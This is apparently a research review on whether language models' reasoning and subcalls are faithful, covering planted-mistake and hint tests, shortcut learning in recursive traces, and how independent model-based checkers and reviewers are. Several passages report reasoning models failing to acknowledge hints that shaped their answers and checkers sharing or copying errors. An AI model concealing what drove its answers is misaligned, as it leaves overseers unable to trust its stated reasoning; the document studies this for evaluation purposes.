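Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine the process that produced them. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient. They also point out that a model may ignore a planted mistake because it can answer from the question alone, which is plausible when the model gets four in five questions right without reasoning.

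Radhakrishnan and colleagues accept much of this. They have no access to the true cause of the model's answers, and they say that better tools, perhaps ones that analyse the model's internal computation, could change their conclusions. They defend those conclusions by pointing out that several fairly independent tests agree. The tests agree well on isolated decomposition, which does best on truncation, planted mistakes and suggested answers. They agree poorly on shared decomposition, which does better than chain of thought on planted mistakes but worse on suggested answers. The paper still ranks shared decomposition as more faithful than chain of thought overall, by rescaling the measures and averaging them with equal weight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that such measures capture distinct aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable,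 so the average is less informative than the separate results.

Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence if the tests are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked seven measures, including truncation and planted mistakes, in cases where they knew the right result. They altered what a model knew in two ways that led to the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because it has Berlin as the capital and the other London. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version under test, but all seven often did no better than chance.

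This is a serious problem for anyone certifying that a particular explanation is faithful, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) confirms that there is still no accepted measure for cases where the true reasoning is unknown. It matters less for testing whether subanswers influence the root. The planted-mistake test changes a subanswer and checks whether the final answer changes. If it does, that is direct evidence of influence, even though it doesn't show how the root arrived at its choice. The test can't rule out that the root also used something else, such as the user's suggestion or its own solution to the original question.

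### Reasoning models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Research on these models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested them in a single context, but it is still relevant to the root call, which reads the whole question.

Reasoning models often don't mention what influenced their answers. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier tests found that they mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of opposite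 questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A, and found rates of unfaithful reasoning between almost zero and 13% in leading models.

Isolated subquestions might help with comparisons like these. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model split the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore into a separate subquestion about each band's formation date, and the answers were 1996 and 2004. A root biased toward "yes" could not have changed those dates to fit its answer, although it could still have ignored them.

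Reasoning models also produce working that the user doesn't normally see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and compared their working with their visible answers. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced a model, the model didn't acknowledge it in either text. When a model acknowledged the hint in its working, it left it out of the visible answer 55.4% of the time. A log of only the messages between nodes would also miss influences acknowledged only in the working, so it should include the root's working from the recomposition stage.

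It is hard to predict whether a reasoning model would follow its children's answers more or less closely than the 2023 model did. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models often copied a plausible but wrong final value inserted into their reasoning. But *RFEval* (2026) describes "silent corrections", in which a model abandons planted faulty reasoning without acknowledging the change. Faithfulness scores averaged 24% and 28% on two kinds of task where the model has to fix any local error before it can finish, compared with 70% on another. Adding reinforcement learning to models already trained on worked examples consistently lowered the scores.

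A silent correction would occur in a tree if, in the earlier multiplication with a slip, the root received the wrong sum but still returned the correct answer, 1,761,669. The root would have found that answer without relying on its children, so the planted-mistake test would count the subanswer as having no effect. A more capable root could therefore make the program more accurate while weakening the evidence that many nodes produced the answer.

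A repeat of the comparison could also avoid most of the original confounds. The tester would have the root write one set of subquestions, then have the children answer it once in a shared context and once in isolated contexts. The root would receive each set of answers separately, with the same recomposition prompt and no instruction to defer, so that only the children's contexts differed. To separate the children's share of the bias from the root's, the tester would run each version with and without a wrong suggestion, and with the suggestion shown to the root only when it writes the subquestions or only when it combines the answers.

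## What a trained model learns when it can read beyond the subproblem

What a model reads while it trains on recursive runs can change which rule it learns. Yang and colleagues study this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by training two models on the same runs, with the same next tokens to predict. The full-trace model reads everything written so far, including the work done in other calls. The isolated model reads only its current subproblem and the answers its subcalls have returned. The two models did about equally well on problems like those in training. On other problems, the full-trace model often failed almost completely, while the isolated model stayed mostly accurate.

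### The shortest rule that fits

The paper's theory treats learning as choosing the shortest rule that fits every training example. Length is measured in bits. For a neural network, it is the length of a description of the architecture plus a fixed number of bits for each parameter. Short rules are scarce, since at most 2^*k* rules can have a length of *k* bits or less.

This works well if new problems come from the same source as the training examples. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 random examples right, so bad rules rarely survive, and there are too few short rules for many to survive by luck. If the true rule takes *k* bits and the learner sees *n* examples, then with probability 1 − δ the chosen rule's error rate is at most

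(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7%.

The guarantee doesn't extend to problems from a different source. Suppose the task is to recognise strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training examples are all the strings of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits every example and may be shorter than a rule that compares the counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it agrees with the intended rule on the training examples and is shorter.

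### What full access costs on familiar problems

A model that reads the full trace can learn many more rules than an isolated model, but it doesn't need far more training data if it can express the isolated model's rule compactly. The paper's Theorem 4 proves that it can, using the earlier construction of a transformer that reads everything but ignores text outside the subproblem.

Each message's tokens belong to two nodes, which complicates that construction. A subquestion's tokens are part of the parent's text while the parent is writing them, and they become the start of the child's text once the subquestion is complete. An answer passes from child to parent in the same way. The full-trace model therefore keeps two internal versions of each of these tokens and runs copies of the isolated model's layers on both. The number of copies is fixed, so the parameter count grows only by a constant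 factor.

If the isolated rule takes *k* bits, the full-trace version takes at most *Ck* + *C*₀ bits, and neither constant depends on the task or the training examples. If *C* were 3 and *C*₀ negligible, the limit in the example above would rise from 0.7% to 2.1%, and three times as many examples would bring it back to 0.7%. So access to the rest of the trace does little harm on familiar problems.

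### Why a shorter rule has to fail somewhere

The full-trace model can also learn rules that use text outside the subproblem. If one of these fits the training examples and is shorter than any isolated rule that fits, a learner that prefers short rules will not pick an isolated one. By Theorem 8, such a rule cannot be invariant. For at least one training subproblem, it predicts the right token in the subproblem's original surroundings but the wrong token when the subproblem is alone.

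The proof is by contradiction. Let *f* be the full-trace rule, and suppose its predictions stay the same when it reads each training subproblem alone. Then *f* also fits the training data as an isolated rule. But *f* is shorter than every isolated rule that fits, so this is impossible. At least one prediction must change, and since *f* was right in the full trace, the changed prediction is wrong.

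The theorem guarantees at least one failure but doesn't estimate how common failures are. It cannot apply if the training data also includes every subproblem on its own, because *f* would then have to get those right. Even so, a model trained on such data might solve a subproblem alone but be misled when it appears inside an unfamiliar problem.

Researchers have found that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours simple solutions in some settings. But it doesn't literally search for the shortest rule, and researchers can't tell from the theory whether it will produce a shortcut in a particular case.

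### Training on the same runs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on expressions modulo 10, built from 21 functions. Some functions call others, and three call themselves, so a short expression can lead to a long computation. For example, add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)) equals 1, and its full trace is 100 tokens long. The full-trace model trains on that trace as one sequence, while the isolated model trains on it as 11 separate pieces. Both are transformers with six layers and about 10.65 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

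When the training and test expressions came from the same source, the isolated model needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the full-trace model caught up and both became nearly perfect. With the largest training sets, the full-trace model was slightly better at predicting individual tokens.

The researchers then trained both models only on computations with full traces of at most 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

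| Length of the full trace, as a multiple of the training limit | Isolated model | Full-trace model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Beyond twice the training limit, the full-trace model did about as well as guessing a random digit, which would be right 10% of the time.

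A longer computation mostly gives the isolated model more subproblems rather than longer ones. In training, the model never had to read more than 115 tokens at once. In the longest group of tests, its accuracy was 85.0% on computations that stayed within 115 tokens at a time and 76.4% on the whole group.

The researchers also trained the models only on computations with at most 10 levels of nested calls and tested them on deeper ones. The isolated model stayed accurate, while the full-trace model got steadily worse with depth. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) also reduced the loss of accuracy at unfamiliar depths by breaking problems up. Its program uses one model to find a subexpression that is ready to solve and another to replace it with its value.

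The length results do not show that the full-trace model had learned a shortcut, because some of its collapse may come from length alone. Both models represent each position in a sequence with its own set of learned numbers. If no training sequence reaches position 2,000, the numbers for that position are never trained. The full-trace model encounters such positions in the longer tests, while the isolated model restarts its position count with each subproblem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors on longer tests don't identify what the model learned, and they ran a separate experiment to find out.

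### An inner value that equals the answer

The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data and removed it from the test data. Every training expression had the form add(square(square(*Z*)), *Y*), where *Z* is an inner expression that takes many steps to evaluate. If *Z* has the value *z*, squaring it twice gives *z*⁴. They set *Y* to *z* − *z*⁴ modulo 10, so the final answer was always *z*. The full-trace model could copy *z* from earlier in the trace without doing the addition. For the test, they chose new values for *Y*, so copying no longer worked.

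For example, *Z* could be accum_sum(3, 1), which adds 3, 2 and 1 to a starting value of 1 and returns 7.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | add(square(square(accum_sum(3, 1))), 6) | add(square(square(accum_sum(3, 1))), 5) |
| Inner value | 7 | 7 |
| Inner value after squaring twice | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 6 |
| Answer from copying the inner value | 7 | 7 |

The isolated root receives the 1 but not the 7. It can't work backwards from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all become 1 when squared twice. It reads the inner expression, but it would have to evaluate that expression again to get the 7.

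On new expressions that kept the shortcut, both models scored 100%. On expressions without it, the isolated model scored 87.3% and the full-trace model scored 7.0%. The full-trace model returned the inner value in 92.7% of these cases. It almost certainly had to evaluate the inner expression correctly to do this, so it had learned most of the task. It failed at the final addition, which it had never needed to do at the root.

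The isolated model's errors may have a different cause. The formula for *Y* gives only 0, 2, 6 or 8, so a 5 in that place was also new to the isolated model's root. The isolated model's guarantee covers only subproblems whose text appeared in training, and the root's text in the test often had not appeared there.

### Five other cues

The researchers planted five other cues in the same way. The table gives percentages on test expressions where the cue no longer matched the answer. All sums are modulo 10.

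| Planted cue | Isolated model correct | Full-trace model correct | Full-trace answers that matched the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number used in an inner step whose result is discarded | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| The sum of the first three inner results | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| The sum of the last three inner results | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| The sum of the positions where an inner result is 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
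| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position in the trace | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The task in the last row is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The full-trace model was right only 9.7% of the time because it kept following the cue after the researchers had reversed the relationship between the cue and the answer.

The isolated model succeeded partly because the researchers chose cues that it couldn't read. They excluded variants in which the root received the inner value in a disguised but decodable form, because the isolated model could then learn the same shortcut. Isolation therefore protects against a cue only if the cue stays out of the answers and subquestions, unlike the one in the leading question about kettle complaints.

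### Correct answers from invalid searches

In the copying experiment, a model scored 100% on familiar problems without learning to do the last step at the root. High test scores therefore don't show that a model solved the subproblems, even when the test problems are new. The harm from leakage shows only when the surrounding context changes or somebody checks the steps.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues trained all three methods on the same searches for forced wins in 4 × 4 Go, then checked the steps. A search counted as valid only if its moves were all legal, the results from every child were correct, and each verdict followed from those moves and results.

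| Measure (%) | Chain of thought | Erasing finished work | Isolated recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Correct verdict from a valid search | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Complete search reproduced | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Complete search reproduced, when longer than in training | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |

The three methods have almost equal scores in the first row, but about 15 of the chain of thought's 96.9 percentage points are correct verdicts from invalid searches. With only two possible verdicts and a small board, a model can often reach the right verdict without a valid search.

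### From flat traces to forks

A flat trace exposes more than a fork does. Each of the six planted cues is either in the work of finished nodes or in the answer's position in the complete trace. A fork's parent would not have read the inner 7, because a fork leaks information from parent to child. The proof of Theorem 8 also applies to forks, since it requires only that one learner reads the subproblem alone and another reads more. The experiments with planted cues do not test forks.

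In the Go experiment, the method that erases finished work is the closest to a fork. While the model examines a position, its context still contains the unfinished text of the positions above, but only the results of finished branches. On longer searches, this method reproduced 5.6% of traces, compared with 1.0% for chain of thought and 38.5% for isolated recursion. Most of the gain therefore came from hiding the parent's unfinished text from the child. This may have helped because that text contained misleading cues, or just because it was long.

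Both sets of experiments used small models trained from scratch on a single artificial task. A large pretrained model has already learned arithmetic and much else from varied text, so a shortcut in one set of training runs might affect it less.

### Evidence from large pretrained models

Nobody appears to have planted such cues in the training of a large model, but Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, repeated the length experiment with one. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model read the whole input itself, it often scored higher in training than the recursive program did, but it improved less on the long versions. The recursive program's scores on long inputs stayed close to its training scores.

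Subcalls account for only part of this. On tasks that ordinary code can solve, such as following links through a graph, a program without subcalls also handled longer inputs well. Its advantage came from keeping the input in a Python session and out of the model's context. Subcalls mattered more on tasks that require a judgement about each entry, such as sorting thousands of questions by topic.

The training didn't always carry over to other tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised the recursive program's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, but the share of runs that used any subcalls fell from 49.5% to 35.8%. With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, the average rose by only 2.4 points.

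Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of context. Zhang and colleagues trained a model called RLM-27B, selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time, and joined them at random into chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next. If it had solved the tasks as reliably in a chain as on their own, it would have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one context.

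After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, the model completed 77.5%. A hint to do this, without the training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. The extra training may have helped in other ways, but the shortfall from 90% suggests that earlier tasks in the context interfered with later ones.

A more direct test of invariance keeps the problem fixed and changes only the text around it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, alone and in other settings. Qwen3.5-27B solved 74.5% of the problems alone, 67.8% when a long passage of Shakespeare came first, and 62.4% when each request contained two unrelated problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 82.8%, 80.3% and 67.0% in the same three settings.

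The models' reasoning was also shorter in the other settings. With the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 16,415 tokens per problem instead of 28,771. The researchers read the reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-32B, and found no sign that the passage had confused it. The model typically dismissed the passage as irrelevant in a few words. Most of the reduction occurred after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

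To separate the effect of the surrounding text from that of the reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from this model, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again. The model stopped within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases when only the problem came before the reasoning, and in 46% when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came before the problem. The model therefore fails what is in effect a substitution test. The irrelevant text contained no clue to the answer, so the model was not taking a shortcut, but the text still changed how thoroughly it checked its work.

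Context related to the problem can do more damage. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution. On 21 fairly hard competition problems, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell from 58.6% to 20.5%. GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Most models still lost accuracy when told outright that the solution was wrong. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' answers were closer in structure to the incorrect expressions when the models had seen those expressions than when they had not.

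Models can also make further mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which found that step-by-step reasoning did not prevent this in Google's Gemma 3 models.

A fork that inherits its parent's failed attempt is in a similar position, although its subquestion will usually differ from the problem the parent got wrong. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that inherited errors may matter less with today's stronger models. But those results cover only competition mathematics, where a model can check a proposed solution more easily than it could check a parent's draft conclusion about a product recall.

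## Whether separate contexts make checks independent

Programs also make subcalls that check or repeat earlier work. Agreement between two subcalls is evidence that the answer is right, but only to the extent that they tend to make different mistakes. Separate contexts stop a checker from copying a mistake out of the parent's text, but the checker may still make the same mistake by itself.

### What it means for errors to be independent

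Suppose a report contains 100 errors and the root sends it to two children, each of which misses 20 of them. The misses are independent if knowing that one child missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. In that case, the second child misses about 20% of the 20 errors the first one missed, so about four go undetected. If both children miss the same 20 errors, the second finds nothing that the first didn't.

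Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If two checkers miss errors at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both rates are 20%, this equals 4% + 16% × ρ, so a correlation of only 0.25 doubles the joint miss rate from 4% to 8%.

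Isolated children's misses can be correlated even though no text passes between them. Suppose the model always catches half of the 100 errors and misses each of the other half in 40% of runs. Each child still misses 20% overall. Two separate runs both miss any given error in the harder half 16% of the time, so on average both children miss 8 of the 100 errors, the same number as with a correlation of 0.25. Both children would pass the substitution test, which detects the influence of the parent's context but not a shared difficulty with certain items.

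In the most extreme case, a child with no randomness in its output receives exactly the same subquestion twice, so its second answer repeats the first.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for checking in separate contexts. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

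The main versions differ in what the model reads while it answers the checking questions:

- Joint: the draft, the questions and the answers so far, all in one context.
- Two-step: the questions and the answers so far, without the draft.
- Factored: a single question, without the draft or the other questions. The name comes from the factored decomposition of Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

The researchers compared them using Llama 65B. The table gives scores out of 100. For the two list tasks, the score is the percentage of listed items that are correct. The third task's score also penalises missing answers. For the last task, the score is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic fact-checker supports.

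| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing people by profession and birthplace | 17 | 29 | 36 | 32 |
| Listing members of Wikipedia categories | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Questions with several answers | 39 | 46 | Not reported | 48 |
| Biographies | 55.9 | 60.8 | Not reported | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, although on the last two it added less than the checking did. Hiding the other questions too made no consistent difference, though each list task had fewer than 60 questions. The draft therefore seems to have been the harmful part of the context. Some of the improvement came from deleting items. On the birthplace task, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut right ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

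A draft's claim can still reach an isolated checker through the wording of the question. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the claim, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does not. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version scored 22 with open questions and 19 with yes-or-no questions. The joint version scored 15 with either kind, which is consistent with the model reading the claim in the draft anyway.

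The method relies on the model having learned facts that it failed to use in its draft. On the birthplace task, only about 17% of the names Llama listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested the method where models often lack the needed facts, by asking four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for properties of chemicals and materials. Checking lowered the error rate from 21.7% to 18.8% on molecular formulas and from 31.3% to 29.5% on formation energies, but the rate on crystal symmetry stayed almost the same, going from 5.8% to 6.0%.

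Most of the wrong formulas were for obscure or recent compounds. A model that never learned a compound's formula can't supply it in a fresh context either. When the researchers instead checked the models' claims against a database and gave the models the correct value after each detected mistake, the error rate on formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Other programs have a subcall review a finished piece of work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in a fresh session than in the session that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. It then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for 360 review sessions.

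The score, F1, combines the share of reported problems that match planted errors with the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Song published the results in March 2026 and reanalysed them that October in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026).

| What the reviewer reads | F1 in March (%) | F1 in October (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The piece alone, in a fresh session | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| The piece and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8 | 23.8 |
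| The session that produced the piece | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| That session and a first review | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The March version reported that a fresh session given only the piece beat every alternative, with a p-value of 0.008 against a single review in the original session. In the October version, after changes to both the data and the test, the p-value for the same comparison is 0.26, which is not significant.

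An audit of the records found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of reviews in the original session appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run. This raised the average for that condition from 24.6 to 27.1, which implies that the excluded run had scored about 19.6.

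The March p-value also came from the first run alone, although the scores in the table were averages over three runs. The first run was the only one in which the fresh session with the piece alone ranked first. Its reviews found 56 of the planted errors in that run, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. The October test uses each piece's average over all the usable runs.

Only one difference remained significant in the reanalysis. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, lower than a review in a fresh session, so Song now recommends a fresh session only for people who want a second review. Language is a confound even in this comparison, because many fresh-session reviews were in English and most of the others were in Korean, while the program that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with a Korean text.

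The experiment may also understate the value of a fresh session. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the production session contained no reasoning in their favour. A fresh session might help more when the reviewer's original context contains an argument for the mistake.

### Reviewers that adopt the answer they read

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (October 2026), Zhang and Shrestha measured what happens when a reviewer reads another model's answer before giving its own. They paired 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters in 96 combinations of answerer and reviewer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Every model also answered alone, so the researchers knew what each reviewer would have answered without seeing the other model's work.

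One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, correctly answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote the correct limit of 31 but gave the same list ending at 29 and answered 10.

Reviewers often gave up right answers. On questions that only the reviewer had answered correctly when working alone, its final answer was right 40% of the time if it was the stronger of the two models and 17% of the time if it was the weaker. In more than half of the cases where reviewers gave up a right answer, they switched to the other model's wrong answer.

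A second pass alone might make reviewers change right answers to wrong ones. To test this, Zhang and Shrestha ran a control in which the reviewer got the same questions and instructions, but with its own earlier answer in place of the other model's. The table counts answers that the reviewer had got right and the other model had got wrong.

| Subject | Right answers at stake | Kept after reading its own answer | Kept after reading the other model's |
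|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 468 | 467 | 306 |
| Knowledge | 493 | 449 | 218 |

The second pass therefore explains very little of the loss. Self-review changed each model's total score by at most five questions out of 500. It corrected almost nothing on balance, so the control doesn't show that models are good at checking their own work. In both conditions, the reviewer tended to return whatever answer it had read.

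Telling the reviewer to work independently did not help. In a further test, the instructions told it to solve the question and state its own answer before using the other model's solution, which was already in its context. It kept 55% of the right answers at stake, compared with 61% under the ordinary instructions. When it stated a right answer first, it kept that answer in 143 of 144 cases. The losses happened earlier, while it was solving the question. Of the 479 stated answers that differed from the reviewer's answers in a separate run, 270 matched the other model's answer. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 had similar trouble ignoring a person's race and gender when told to.

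Having both models answer separately and then choosing between the answers is a better use of two calls. Zhang and Shrestha's selector, a small classifier that uses features such as answer length and token probabilities, was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and 2.7 points more accurate than the reverse. These results come mostly from small models without extended reasoning. On two mathematics tests where Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it still scored about 3 points lower with review than alone.

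### Whether the answer or the length does the damage

A subcall that inherits its parent's context reads a long text that may include the parent's conclusion. Either the length or the conclusion could affect the subcall's work, but the evidence suggests that the conclusion matters more when the subcall is a checker.

Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers read only a question and one answer of at most 4,096 tokens, but abandoned 35% of the right answers at stake in mathematics and 56% in knowledge. Input length can't explain these losses, because the input was also short in the self-review control, where the reviewers kept nearly all of the right answers. Long irrelevant text seems to do less harm. The Shakespeare passage in the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by less than 7 points, although that figure covers all questions, not just those where a wrong answer could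 mislead the model.

The fresh-session results fit this pattern. Song estimates that a typical production session exceeds 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review. If the sessions in the experiment were close to these lengths, removing most of the context gained only 1.5 points.

The timing of a prior answer may matter too. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, gave one leading model incorrect claims at different points in its work. When the model could not verify a claim, it adopted the claim 54.2% of the time if it read the claim first, and 31.6% if it had already committed to its own answer. When it could verify fully, it adopted claims that it read first only 4.2% of the time. Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The prompts that produced the 54.2% and 31.6% rates also differed in length, which may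 account for part of that gap.

A fork that checks its parent's draft reads the draft first, which was the worse order in Liu's experiment. None of these studies varies length and exposure separately. A tester could do this by running the same checking subcall in four versions, with and without the parent's conclusion and with and without a long neutral text. Until someone runs this test, a developer who has to give a checker a long context should probably at least remove the parent's conclusion.

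### Errors that survive isolation

Isolation prevents a checker from anchoring on its parent's text, but the two usually still share weights, so they can make the same errors. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, then judged proposed answers in fresh contexts. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

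All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, even though the researchers hid which model wrote each answer. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and for errors that any judge would find plausible. A fresh context therefore doesn't remove this preference, even though it contains no record that the model wrote the answer. Presumably whatever made the answer look right to the model the first time does so again.

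Jin and colleagues also removed the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. Anchoring can't explain this, because the model couldn't see the proposed answer. The rate may be lower outside medical images, since in a separate comparison models accepted far more wrong answers about medical images than about general ones.

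Repeating a subcall mainly helps with errors that vary from run to run. If a model gets a question wrong in 80% of its runs, a majority vote among three isolated runs will be wrong about 90% of the time if the wrong runs agree with one another. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ten separate runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. If the runs had been independent and each wrong 20% of the time, fewer than one unanimous value in a million would have been wrong.

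Using a different model makes a check somewhat more independent. In the October reanalysis, Song compared which planted errors different reviewers found. Of the errors that at least one of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52.2%. This overlap was 59.9% between a fresh session and the original one, so changing the context had no clear effect on which errors Claude noticed. With models from other companies, the overlap fell to between 37% and 46%.

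Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The mixed pair's misses were not independent either. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so they would have missed about 54 of the same errors if their misses were independent, but they missed 65.

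Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in 15 open-weight models. They used classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With one type of classifier, the share of false statements that both members of a pair accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The same drop in correlation would reduce joint misses by only 1.6 percentage points in the example of two checkers that each miss 20%.

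A checker can do more if it has evidence that the original answer didn't use. In Zhang and colleagues' VeriHarness program, one subcall looks for evidence to settle disagreements between runs, and another looks for evidence against the points the runs agree on. Both can open the source files and recompute figures. With Claude Opus 4.8, the program raised the average score on five benchmarks from 49.6 to 56.1. Putting both investigations in one context lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so their isolation from each other accounted for little of the gain.

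Changing the question can also help, even when the checker has the same weights and evidence. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh copy then received only the image and a question about that detail, with both answers hidden. This method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the proposed answer. The isolated child was a more useful checker when it answered a narrower question than the one the model had already got wrong.

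## What isolation costs and the case for passing more context

A checker needs little besides a claim and some evidence, so isolation suits it. But a subcall that writes code, looks things up or carries out one step of a plan may do the wrong work if it doesn't know the goal, the earlier decisions or the failed attempts. This partly explains why isolated decomposition lost 3.8 points of accuracy in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Some developers conclude that a subcall should read everything its parent has read.

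### The argument for full context

The best-known version of this argument is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its first principle, quoted in *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025), is "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the record of everything an agent has done, including the files it read and the answers it received. The second principle is that actions involve unstated decisions, and that the result suffers when those decisions conflict.

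In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gives the example of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One child builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and another draws a bird from a different game altogether. Each child has only the information the parent gave it. Yan expects such losses to grow as a user goes back and forth with the parent, because the requests become more detailed and the parent fails to pass on some of the details.

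Copying the parent's trace into every child would restore those details, but it wouldn't stop two children that run at the same time from choosing different styles or code libraries, because they make those choices after the copy. Yan therefore prefers to run subagents one after another, so that each reads what the previous one did. This objection applies to parallel forks as much as to parallel isolated children.

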